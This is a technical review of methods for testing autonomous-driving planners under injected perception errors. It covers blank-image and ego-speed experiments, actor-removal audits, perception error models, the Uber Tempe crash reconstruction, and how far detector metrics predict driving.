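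A comparison with a planner that sees no actors shows whether the scenarios required a reaction. If that planner scores nearly as well, the test cannot show much about how any planner handles perception errors. Benchmark designers can also remove easy scenes in advance. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that the makers of NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, used a planner that keeps its velocity constant to find and discard near-trivial scenes.

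Finally, driving may have got worse while the score hardly moved, so a tester should inspect collisions separately. Suppose noise raises the collision rate from 3.4% to 5.9%, scenarios with a collision score 0, and the rest average 88. The mean score then falls only from 85.0 to 82.8. Collisions have risen by almost three quarters, but the score curve looks nearly flat, and slightly smoother driving in the other scenarios could cancel out even that small drop.

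CARLA's driving score can even rise when driving gets worse. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, point out that a car that drives further with the same rate of infractions may get a lower score. Suppose a route is 10 km long, the car commits an infraction every 2 km, and each infraction multiplies the score by 0.6. A car that gets stuck just after its first infraction scores 20 × 0.6 = 12, while one that completes the route scores 100 × 0.6⁵ = 7.8. Noise that brings the car to a permanent stop could therefore raise its score. Gerstenecker and colleagues use a normalised version of the score for long routes. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) raises a related concern about whether NAVSIM's score retains the information about other actors that planners are supposed to use, and traces a failure to the score itself.

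### Good scores with blank images

The most influential evidence that planners can score well without perception comes from open-loop tests on nuScenes. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined VAD, an end-to-end planner that detects actors and lanes in camera images and also receives the ego vehicle's motion. The researchers degraded the images or misreported the vehicle's speed without retraining VAD.

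In the table, trajectory error is the distance from the human driver's path, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds. The curb rate is the share of plans that cross the edge of the road, and the detection score measures how well VAD still finds objects.

| Change to the input | Trajectory error | Collision rate | Curb rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
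| Artificial rain in the images | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Ego speed × 0.5 | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Ego speed × 1.5 | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |
| Ego speed × 0 | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD could not detect anything, but its trajectory error, the average distance from the human path, grew by only 9 cm. Li and colleagues conclude that its planning remained largely unaffected. The collision rate supports this less clearly, because it rose by about 60%, and at the three-second horizon it rose from 0.67% to 1.21%. The cameras did help VAD plan, but its trajectory error did not reflect most of that benefit.

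Li and colleagues also ran the comparison with planners that receive no information about actors. Ego-MLP, a small network, receives only the ego vehicle's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command. Its trajectory error was 0.35 m and its collision rate 0.37%, about the same as VAD's. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed was clearly worse, with an error of 0.83 m and a collision rate of 1.08%, but still better than a version of VAD without ego-motion input, which had an error of 1.25 m and a collision rate of 1.09%.

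Planners can do this well without seeing traffic because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually good enough. The recorded motion of the ego vehicle probably also carries information about the traffic. If the human driver has begun to brake for a van, the measured deceleration reflects the van's presence without any camera. In closed loop the planner loses this information, because the car brakes only if the planner has commanded it.

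The large errors caused by wrong ego speeds are harder to interpret. A plan for the next three seconds has to start from the current speed, so even an excellent planner would plan too short a path if its input put that speed at zero. Halving the speed and raising it by half both produced an error of about 3.2 m, roughly half the error at zero speed, as expected if the planned distance grew in proportion to the reported speed. These errors show that the plan depends heavily on ego speed, but only the results with blank images suggest that it depends on little else.

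The choice of measure also matters. With the speed set to zero, the curb rate fell by half, because a car that hardly moves rarely leaves the road. In another comparison, an optimisation step in UniAD, a similar planner, would have looked like an improvement to a tester who measured only collisions. It cut planned collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the curb rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Wrong ego speed in closed loop

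Li and colleagues tested VAD only in open loop. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, repeated the speed-error tests and added closed-loop ones. They blame the early mixing of ego motion into image features in planners like VAD. Their own planner, AdaptiveAD, makes one plan from the scene without this early mixing and another with it, then merges the two.

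The closed-loop results come from Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes. Tang and colleagues trained their own copy of VAD, so its trajectory errors are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Reported ego speed | Trajectory error, VAD / AdaptiveAD | Driving score, VAD / AdaptiveAD | Successful routes, VAD / AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m / 0.47 m | 44.35 / 49.47 | 16.91% / 19.23% |
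| × 0.5 | 3.05 m / 2.41 m | 41.22 / 45.81 | 13.18% / 16.44% |
| × 1.5 | 3.22 m / 2.74 m | 22.78 / 29.88 | 7.27% / 9.54% |
| × 0 | 5.54 m / 4.08 m | 14.63 / 19.91 | 3.45% / 5.82% |

Setting the speed to zero raised VAD's trajectory error by more than 800% and AdaptiveAD's by almost 770%, although Tang and colleagues describe AdaptiveAD as having "markedly greater resilience". The absolute increases differ more, because AdaptiveAD started from a smaller error. The false speed added 4.9 m to VAD's error and 3.6 m to AdaptiveAD's, about a quarter less. But in closed loop, both planners lost just under 30 points of driving score. AdaptiveAD scored higher than VAD with the wrong speed mainly because it also scored higher with the correct one.

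The open-loop error also doesn't show how much a speed error harms driving. Halving the speed and raising it by half increased VAD's trajectory error by similar amounts, but halving it lowered the driving score by only 3 points, while raising it lowered the score by 22. Overstating the speed probably made the car drive too fast, while understating it left more time to react. Halving the speed still reduced VAD's success rate from 16.9% to 13.2%, or from about 37 routes to 29.

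Both planners failed on at least four fifths of the routes even with clean input, so an unchanged score on this benchmark as distance errors grew would be little evidence that either is robust.

### Planners that ignore the wrong pictures

Vision-language planners can have the same weakness. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several of these planners on about 50,000 nuPlan samples. The standard version receives camera images and text describing the ego vehicle's current motion, recent path and route. It writes out its reasoning and then a trajectory. The table gives nuPlan scores at a three-second horizon.

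| Planner and input | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version, correct images | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Same planner, cropped and noisy images | 91.86 | 90.79 |
| Same planner, images from a contradictory scene | 92.36 | 92.27 |
| Trained without images or written reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Trained with images but without the text on motion and route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

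Images from the wrong scene lowered the two scores by 0.2 points or less, so this planner made almost no use of its cameras. The version trained without images scored just as well, which means that a planner could do well on the benchmark without seeing the traffic. Collision rates were also close, at 2.15% for the standard version and 2.45% for the one without images. The short horizon may partly explain why they were so close, because three seconds leave little time to hit a vehicle that the planner has ignored.

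Small errors in the text had a much larger effect. Song and colleagues added a false sideways component to the ego vehicle's velocity, using a version of the planner that they had trained further with reinforcement learning. A component of 2% of the vehicle's speed moved the end of the trajectory by 0.55 m on average, and one of 10% moved it by 5.89 m. The second shift is more than twice the distance the vehicle would cover by drifting sideways at the added velocity. The planner therefore amplified the error, even though its images were correct.

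Other vision-language planners do use their cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) masked different inputs of two driving models and concluded that vision and the ego vehicle's past motion determine the trajectory, while the written reasoning has little or no influence. In a closed-loop example from *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), a stationary vehicle is added in the car's path. The car slows down when the planner receives images, but without them it continues close to the path of the original recording. Both plans would probably have looked fine on the original recording, which did not contain the stationary vehicle.

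A planner that uses its images can appear to ignore them if the scenes are too uniform. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) checked its method on an artificial policy designed to act on the image. On mostly symmetric frames, replacing the image with a blank one changed only 8.3% of the actions, but a statistical test of the association between input and action still clearly detected the dependence. A low rate of changed decisions is therefore weak evidence that a planner ignores its input, unless the scenes require different decisions.

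### Which road users does the plan depend on?

Deleting everything at once shows whether a planner uses the actors, but not which ones. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, audit planners by removing one actor at a time. If $a$ is the plan for the full scene and $a_{\setminus i}$ the plan without actor $i$, the plan's reliance on that actor is

$$r_i = \lVert a - a_{\setminus i}\rVert_2$$

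High reliance is desirable for the van ahead but not for a mailbox beside the road. Guo and colleagues therefore also estimate whether an actor could physically affect the car. The estimate, $\rho_i$, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the time to collision, the overlap with the car's corridor, the class of the actor and the detector's confidence. Leaving out a factor for reliance that varies with conditions such as weather, the audit score is

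$$\text{PCR}_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}\,(1-\rho_i)$$

and it is set to zero if $\rho_i$ is at least 0.6. Suppose removing the mailbox changes the plan 80% as much as removing the most influential actor does, and its $\rho$ is 0.05. Its score is then 0.76, and the audit flags it, because the threshold is 0.5. A van with the same influence and a $\rho$ of 0.8 scores zero.

Guo and colleagues applied the audit to SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, on 81 nuScenes frames with 4,016 detected actors. Removing a physically relevant actor changed the plan by 0.046 on average, relative to the original plan, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. The ratio of about 9.5 is good evidence that this planner depends mostly on the relevant actors.

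They also report that the most influential irrelevant actor in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, as much as a typical relevant one. This comparison exaggerates the problem because each frame contained about 50 actors, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of dozens of values will be far above their average. It would be fairer to compare that actor with the most influential relevant actor in the same frame.

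The audit also depends on which road users count as irrelevant. A car stopped in the next lane before a crossing is outside the ego vehicle's corridor, but it may be hiding a pedestrian, so a careful planner should slow down. The formula could give that car a low $\rho$, and the audit would then count slowing down as a mistake.

When Guo and colleagues removed the flagged actors from SparseDrive's input, its trajectory error rose only from 0.89 to 0.96 m. They conclude that trajectory error cannot measure which actors a plan depends on. The result fits this conclusion, but the change may also have been small because the flagged actors shifted the planned trajectory only slightly.

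A synthetic test in the same study shows why stability is a poor goal by itself. Guo and colleagues placed an irrelevant object in each scene and measured stability as how little the plan changed. A filter that removed the objects with the most influence on the plan raised stability from 0.82 to 0.97, but it also removed vehicles that mattered. When a relevant vehicle changed its behaviour, for example by braking, the plan responded in the right direction in 69% of cases without the filter and only 17% with it. A noise test also needs similar cases in which the plan has to change, because otherwise the planner that ignores the most will get the best result.

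The tester must also choose the irrelevant objects independently of the filter. Another filter in the study removed every object with a low $\rho$, which was 67% of all objects. It was perfectly stable in a test that deleted the low-$\rho$ objects, because it had already removed them.

### The right reaction in the wrong place

PlanT 2.0 scores 92.4 on Bench2Drive, slightly above the best score Gerstenecker and colleagues list for another learned planner, but it has a failure that deleting actors would not expose. In one scene, the planner normally drives around a construction site in the car's lane. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane or to the side of the road, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones and left only the warning sign, it planned a path straight into the sign.

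In a distance-error test, suppose the construction site stays in the car's lane, but the planner's input places it 3 m to the left. The planner swerves as usual and avoids the real obstacle, so the score does not change. The planner has only learned a fixed manoeuvre that the cones trigger, but the result looks like tolerance of a 3 m error because deleting the site from the input would change the plan, the scenario requires a reaction, and a collision would be easy to detect. To expose this, the tester has to move the obstacle in the simulator as well and check whether the path follows it.

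The same error can also matter at one moment but not the next. In four scenarios with an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic, Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the ego vehicle step by step, as if it had begun to pull out. At 10 to 15 degrees, the speed planned by PlanT 2.0 jumped to that of normal driving, although the oncoming cars were still there. The expert that the planner copied pulls out only when the road is free, so the ego vehicle's angle became a sign that it was safe to go. A wrong distance to an oncoming car might therefore affect the decision to pull out but have no effect once the ego vehicle has turned. An average over the whole manoeuvre would not show this difference.

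These experiments cover only a few scenes, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are. Gerstenecker and colleagues also note that some of the failures may be specific to CARLA or to the expert.

### Can a falling score mislead as well?

Noise can lower the score even when the planner doesn't need more accurate input, because it can create input unlike anything in the training data. For example, adding fresh noise in every frame makes the van jitter as no real vehicle does, and the network may respond badly to the jitter even if each position is accurate enough for safe driving.

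Another PlanT 2.0 experiment shows how unfamiliar input can make a planner seem to need precise input. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. As Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the ego vehicle closer to the car, the planned speed fell, as it should, but at distances below 6 m it rose to 36 km/h, which would have caused a collision. They explain that the training data included no cut-in this late.

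Suppose a tester now reports the parked car at 5 m when it is really at 7 m, and the planner accelerates and hits it. The planner would also accelerate if the car really were at 5 m and perception reported this correctly, so better perception would not solve the problem. The crash therefore does not show that the planner needs distances accurate to within 2 m.

The tester can separate the two causes by moving the actor in the simulator to the reported position and giving the planner accurate input. If the planner then drives well, the original harm came from the mismatch between the input and the actual scene. If it still drives badly, it cannot handle that scene even with perfect perception. Real actors do not jitter, so the tester can instead compare jitter with a constant error of the same size.

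In the control that deletes every actor, a drop in the score also does not prove that the planner uses actors to avoid collisions. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* found that driving can get worse even on streets with no vehicles left to hit. The score may drop because the planner was trained on too few empty streets.

When a language model's output changes with its images, its driving decisions may not have changed. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, 54 of one model's 144 answers to blank frames were unreadable, compared with 1 of 144 for real frames. This difference made the model seem to depend strongly on its images, but the study found no association between the image and the decision among the readable answers.

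A planner can also depend on information without benefiting from it. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, added a vision-language model to an existing planner. The model estimated how far the car could drive before it had to stop, and the system limited the length of the path accordingly. On NAVSIM's standard test set, the system scored 90.2 without any estimates, 88.2 with the model's estimates, and 83.9 with estimates from other scenes. The model's estimates therefore lowered the score by 2 points, although comparing them only with estimates from other scenes would suggest that they raised it by 4.3.

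A learned component in the same study ranked candidate paths using a longer list of facts about the scene. Removing these facts changed its choice in more than a third of frames on a harder test set. Yet it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Noise-injection tests usually compare accurate input with corrupted input. To show that accurate input is useful, they would also need to include a planner designed to work without it.

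### What a change to the input can show

If only one input changes and the plan changes with it, the plan depends on that input. Such experiments are valuable because they require no theory of how the network works. If the output varies randomly, the change must also exceed that variation, which can be large. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, one model repeated its answer for only 21% of identical images.

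The conclusion also applies only to the errors and scenes tested. PlanT 2.0 slowed down as the parked car got closer, but this response reversed when the distance fell below 6 m. A test that stopped at 7 m would have shown no sign of this failure.

An unchanged plan is weaker evidence, because two actors may give the planner the same reason to brake. If two stopped cars are close together in the lane, the planner may brake in much the same way when either one is missing from the input. Each car seems irrelevant, although deleting both would cause a collision. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their audit, which can miss a shortcut that relies a little on each of many actors.

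Changing the input also cannot show why the plan depends on it. PlanT 2.0's path depends on the traffic cones, but the network might not represent the warning sign at all, or it might represent the sign and have learned that only the cones matter. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute most of the failures to a lack of variety in the training data. This is plausible because the expert's driving contains the same patterns, but confirming it would require training the planner on more varied data and repeating the tests.

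To learn what a planner represents internally, researchers have to examine the network itself. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* does this by predicting the surrounding vehicles from the model's internal features. With more training data, the models became better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles, but it remained unclear whether they reliably identified the ones most critical for safety. Probing alone cannot show whether information in the network affects the plan, so combining it with changes to the same planner's input would be more informative. If a probe can recover the van's distance from the network, but changing that distance in the input does not change the plan, the planner has the information and does not use it.

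## How closely does injected noise resemble real perception errors?

A degradation curve shows how a planner responds to injected errors. It predicts driving on real streets only if real perception systems make similar errors. Independent Gaussian noise and random deletion are the easiest errors to generate, but real detectors also fail in ways that neither reproduces.

### The errors before a fatal crash

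One night in March 2018, an automated car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until it hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

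| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | other | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
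| 1.2 s | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The changes of class were harmful because the software predicted an object's motion from its class and past positions, and ignored the past positions whenever the class changed. After a change, it usually treated the woman as stationary, and it didn't consider a stationary object in the next lane an obstacle. When her class stayed the same for a moment, it expected the supposed vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane. It did not predict in either case that she would cross in front of the car.

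A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact might just have been early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 48 m away, travelling at about 20 m/s, and needed about 42 m to stop within the software's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could build up. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 m away, and a safeguard against false alarms then delayed braking for another second.

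Perception was only part of the cause. The NTSB names the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while she looked at her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

To reproduce this sequence, a tester would have to change the woman's class several times within seconds and discard her history each time. Neither of the two usual kinds of noise does this. Gaussian noise would have shifted her box, and random deletion would have removed it for some frames, but the car detected her early and kept tracking her. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep the history when the class changes.

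### What simple noise leaves out

Real errors persist across frames and grow with distance and occlusion, and independent noise does not reproduce these patterns. *PEM* adds that errors depend on the actor, since large objects are easier to detect, slow ones are easier to track, and dark surfaces are harder for lidar.

Neighbouring actors can also share an error. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to merge into a 20 m gap between two cars, and a slightly misaligned camera reports both cars 2 m too far ahead. The planner receives the correct gap length but the wrong position. If each car instead has an independent position error with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, the error in the gap's length has a standard deviation of about 2.1 m. Independent noise therefore tests whether the planner misjudges the gap's length, but it rarely shifts both cars by the same amount.

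Misses with a common cause are more dangerous than independent ones. The detector in *Occlusion for Free* missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians. If two such pedestrians stand behind the same van and the misses are independent, the detector misses both about 7% of the time. If the van causes both misses, it could miss both close to 27% of the time.

Tracking can fail even when every box has zero position error. Suppose two cyclists ride side by side, 3 m apart, and the tracker swaps their identity numbers between two frames half a second apart. Each cyclist then appears to have moved 3 m sideways, at 6 m/s. A planner that works out speeds from past positions could predict that one of them will move quickly into its lane.

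Randomly scattered ghost objects also poorly imitate a camera's duplicate detections, which often appear in the ego vehicle's lane because the real road user is there.

### Perception error models

A *perception error model* approximates the combined effect of the sensors and the perception software by turning the true scene into one that a particular perception system might have reported. Gaussian noise is the simplest such model, because its errors do not depend on the scene. Better models make the errors depend on the actor, and then also on its surroundings.

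Wong and colleagues compared simulated perception errors at five levels of detail. Their models imitate both the bounding box for each road user and the forecast of its motion.

- *No noise* gives the planner the true boxes and the true future motion.
- *Gaussian noise* adds errors of the same typical size to every actor, and deletes actors at random at the real system's overall miss rate.
- *Multimodal noise* deletes actors in the same way, but draws the other errors from a mixture of several bell curves, fitted to the real system's errors.
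- *Actor noise* uses a small neural network that reads one actor's box and motion, then predicts the error and the chance of a miss for that actor.
- *Context noise* uses a larger network that reads the whole scene from above, including the road map and the areas hidden from the sensor. It outputs a complete set of boxes and forecasts, and is the only one of the five that can produce false positives.

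*PEM* requires the car to behave with a model of perception errors as it would with the real perception system, so a realistic spread of errors is not enough to make the model valid.

### Does simple noise predict what a planner will do?

Wong and colleagues tested this on recorded drives from North American cities. They ran a real lidar system, PnPNet, on the recordings and gave its output to a planner. They then gave the same planner each of the five imitations and compared the resulting plans. The table shows the results for PLT, a planner that learned from human driving.

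| Noise model | Distance between plans after 3 s | Share of real collisions reproduced | Overlap of collision scenarios | False collisions per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 cm | 58.2% | 52.9% | 10 |
| Gaussian | 15.9 cm | 92.7% | 34.5% | 169 |
| Multimodal | 18.0 cm | 93.6% | 25.2% | 271 |
| Actor | 7.0 cm | 63.6% | 57.6% | 10 |
| Context | 5.6 cm | 74.3% | 65.1% | 14 |

A "real" collision here is a scenario in which the car would hit something within three seconds when it plans with PnPNet's output. The overlap is the number of scenarios that end in a collision with both inputs, divided by the number that do so with at least one. The last column follows from the two before it. If $r$ is the share of real collisions reproduced and $o$ the overlap, the number of false collisions per real one is

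$$\frac{r}{o}-1$$

Gaussian and multimodal noise reproduced nearly all the real collisions, but only because they caused so many collisions overall. For every 100 collisions with the real system, there were about 261 with Gaussian noise and 365 with multimodal noise, so testing with either of these simple models would have greatly overestimated the number of collisions. There were 88 with context noise, 74 with actor noise and 68 without noise, so testing with clean input would have underestimated the number by about a third.

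The other planner was an adaptive cruise control that follows the vehicle ahead. Its plans also matched best with context noise, at a distance of 17.6 cm, followed by actor noise (20.0 cm) and no noise (25.2 cm). Multimodal noise (64.9 cm) and Gaussian noise (79.9 cm) matched much less closely.

Gaussian noise may have matched the real system poorly partly because the noise was too large. With this noise, only 34% of the real system's vehicle boxes had a simulated box that overlapped them sufficiently, compared with 93% for the unaltered true boxes. Wong and colleagues used the same spread for the logarithms of a box's width and length as for its position in metres. If their value of 0.1 is the variance, as the notation suggests, a typical error makes a vehicle about 27% narrower or 37% wider, which is a large error for a lidar detector.

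Wong and colleagues fitted the multimodal noise to the real errors, so its size cannot explain the result in the same way. A more likely reason is that the noise affects the wrong actors. Forecasts are usually more accurate for a parked car than for a turning one. Multimodal noise mixes the errors of both, so a parked car beside the ego vehicle can receive an error that the real system would make only for a turning car. Similarly, random deletion can remove a fully visible van directly ahead, which a real lidar system would rarely miss.

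This is strong evidence against judging noise by its average size alone. A tester could reduce the Gaussian noise until it caused the right number of collisions, but those collisions might still happen in different scenarios from the ones real perception errors cause. Someone who used those scenarios to improve the planner would be correcting failures that real errors don't produce.

In a separate comparison, adding the hidden areas to the context model's input left the plan distance for PLT at 4.7 cm, probably because the network can already infer much of this information from the box positions. Adding the road map reduced the distance to 4.2 cm.

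The results cover only plans for the next three seconds and one perception system. That system ran without tracking, so the results cannot show how well any of the models would imitate identity switches or lost tracks. Wong and colleagues also trained the two networks to give a single best estimate of each error, which tends to smooth out rare, large errors. This may be one reason even context noise led to fewer collisions than the real system's errors did.

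### A model that depends on position, occlusion and time

*PEM* uses a simpler model that is easier for a tester to inspect. It runs the perception software from Apollo, an open-source driving system, on nuScenes recordings and compares the output with the labels. The model divides the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10 m wide rings, and distinguishes four levels of visibility. For each combination, it estimates how likely a detected actor is to stay detected and a missed actor to stay missed, as well as the average and spread of the errors in the actor's distance and direction. Where a zone has little data, the model draws on neighbouring zones.

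Three versions of the model imitate a camera, a lidar, and a full set of sensors. In simulation, Apollo drove towards a pedestrian who crossed the road in front of the car. With the lidar or full-sensor model, the car stayed more than 1 m away from her in all 500 runs. With the camera model, it came within 1 m of her in 99.2% of runs.

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not recognise the coming collision. A test that matched only the detection rate would have shown little difference between camera and lidar. When a slower vehicle was also on the road, the car drove more slowly, so it came within 1 m of an obstacle in only 59% of the camera runs.

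*PEM* acknowledges several limits. The model computes errors only for objects that exist, so it produces no false positives and cannot make the car brake for an object that isn't there. For detected objects, it changes only the position, not the size or class. The study did not compare the simulated driving with that of a physical car, which full validation of a model built from real data would require.

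The model treats each actor separately, so misses of neighbouring actors are correlated only through their visibility levels. Whether it detects an actor depends on whether it did so in the previous frame, but it draws a new position error in every frame. A pedestrian's reported position can therefore jitter, and the false speeds this creates may have caused some of the camera model's failures.

Even the division between misses and position errors depends on how far apart a reported object and a real one can be and still count as a match. *PEM* allows up to 10 m, so a van reported 8 m out of place counts as a large position error. Under the stricter nuScenes rules, the same error would count as a miss and a false positive.

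### Does it matter that real errors last?

*Shift & Drift* compares fresh and lasting noise most directly, although it disturbs the car's acceleration and steering instead of its perception. The table gives nuPlan scores at the highest noise level, with other traffic replaying its recorded motion.

| Planner | Type | No noise | Independent noise | Drifting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
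| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PLUTO | imitation and rules | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

Drift lowered the score of PLUTO, which adds rules to imitation, by an extra 4.5 points, about half the extra drop for the two pure imitation planners. Diffusion Planner's results varied by about 7.5 points between random seeds, so the size of its extra drop is uncertain. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because drifting noise gave the lower score in 14 of the 15 comparisons across five planners and three noise levels.

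The drifting errors did more harm although they were smaller. The study used the same value of $\sigma$ for both types, but in the drifting noise $\sigma$ sets how fast the error changes, so with a time constant of 0.5 seconds the error's typical size is only $\sigma/2$. Successive drifting errors add up because they point the same way. At ten steps per second, if the planner did not correct for the noise, drifting errors would put the steering about 1.6 times as far off over several seconds as independent errors would.

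Perception errors may affect the planner differently from injected noise. When noise pushes the car sideways, the planner receives the car's true new position and can steer back. If perception reports the van 2 m too far away, the planner has no accurate measurement to correct the error, so a lasting perception error could do more harm. But a constant error of 2 m does not grow as the car drives, whereas a steering error can carry the car further and further from its lane. We therefore cannot predict from the experiment how many points the planner would lose to lasting perception errors.

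### Using a real perception system instead

Testers don't need to model perception errors if they run the planner on the output of a real perception system. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) did this with the end-to-end model UniAD in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives, renders camera images of them and inserts additional cars. Look kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its learned planner with sixteen textbook planners that follow explicit rules.

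UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. Of those 182, the best textbook planner completed the route in 31, hit a car in 131, and did neither in 20.

Look concludes that the planner, not perception, caused the 31 crashes. These cases show that UniAD's perception was good enough for some planner to avoid crashing. But the two planners' cars moved differently, so their cameras recorded different images and the planners did not receive identical input. For example, the textbook planner started more slowly and may sometimes have had a better view of an obstacle or more time to detect it. Its overall advantage was largest where the two drove at similar speeds, so caution alone does not explain it.

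It is unclear whether perception or the planners were at fault in the 131 shared crashes, because Look did not run the planners on the simulator's true boxes. Doing so would have shown which crashes still happened without perception errors. *Beyond the Benchmark* included such a comparison, so its results can separate perception failures from planner failures.

The study also suggests that results on clean input may not carry over to input with perception errors. On nuPlan, with ground-truth objects, a textbook planner that samples many trajectories along the route scored 90.0, while the planner that later won on HUGSIM scored 81.6. In HUGSIM, with UniAD's perception, the textbook planner scored 34.9 and the winner 41.8. Perception errors may have contributed to the reversal, but the two benchmarks also differ in their scenarios, maps and scoring.

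Real perception produces errors that a tester might not think to inject. When other cars steered towards the ego vehicle, the best textbook planner did no better than UniAD's own planner, because UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn. Adding noise to the cars' current positions would not have reproduced that failure. Testing with real perception is still only as realistic as the rendered images, and HUGSIM inserts only cars, so it reveals little about missed pedestrians.

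### Do detector scores predict driving?

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two complete driving models with the same prediction error on recorded data can drive very differently. A detector's benchmark score may likewise fail to predict how well a car drives with it, so testers may still need noise models or driving tests.

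In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested real detectors. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. Each of the 16 resulting detectors supplied detections to the same learned planner, PlanT, on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The table shows how closely five measures correlated with driving performance, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

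| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in the plan's last waypoint | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Better detectors clearly led to better driving. Surprisingly, the two plan-based measures predicted collisions less well than ordinary detection scores. Schreier and colleagues therefore warn against relying on planner-based measures alone, but they tested only the distance between plans, not PKL or TIP. People surveyed by Philion and colleagues agreed more with PKL than with the nuScenes score, although they were judging which errors looked dangerous rather than which led to crashes.

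The ranking of the measures is uncertain with only 16 detectors. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.62 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.852, and about 0.47 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.784. The detectors also came in pairs that shared a design, so they provide less independent evidence than 16 unrelated detectors would.

Two features of the experiment probably made the correlations higher than they would be in practice. Including half-trained detectors widened the range of quality, which makes a relationship easier to see than it would be among good detectors alone. Schreier and colleagues also computed the detection scores on the same drives in which they counted collisions, whereas developers normally score a detector on a fixed set of recordings.

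Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955, but lowered the correlation between average precision and the driving score. Errors close to the car are more likely to cause a crash, while the driving score also depends on how much of the route the car completes. The best detector measure therefore depends on whether the tester wants to predict collisions or the driving score.

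Computing the detection scores took about four minutes, compared with three days for one detector's driving test. Such scores are a quick way to rule out clearly worse detectors. They are less reliable for choosing between two good ones, especially if the car uses a planner other than PlanT, because that planner may respond to different errors.

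## Can small, plausible errors cause a crash?

A planner can handle nearly all of a detector's errors and still crash because of one rare combination of them. If a tester runs a left turn 1,000 times with random noise and the car never crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a car that makes ten such turns a day would crash about once a month. A degradation curve averages over many draws of noise, so failures this rare hardly affect it.

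### Why random noise rarely finds a failure

If a crash has probability $\mu$, estimating that probability from $N$ random runs gives a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$. Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate that estimating a one-in-a-million crash probability to within 1% takes ten billion runs (*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, 2022).

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used three weeks of computing time on such runs. The Intelligent Driver Model drove the ego vehicle across an intersection, while random noise disturbed the position and velocity it received for one other car. When the other car came from the opposite road, 2.5 million runs produced 1,892 collisions. When it came from the same road as the ego vehicle, 707.2 million runs produced only 1,028. Collisions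 were about 500 times as frequent in the opposite-road case, so an average over both cases would show almost nothing about same-road collisions.

These rates don't apply to a real sensor, because the team chose the noise level to obtain a reasonable number of failures.

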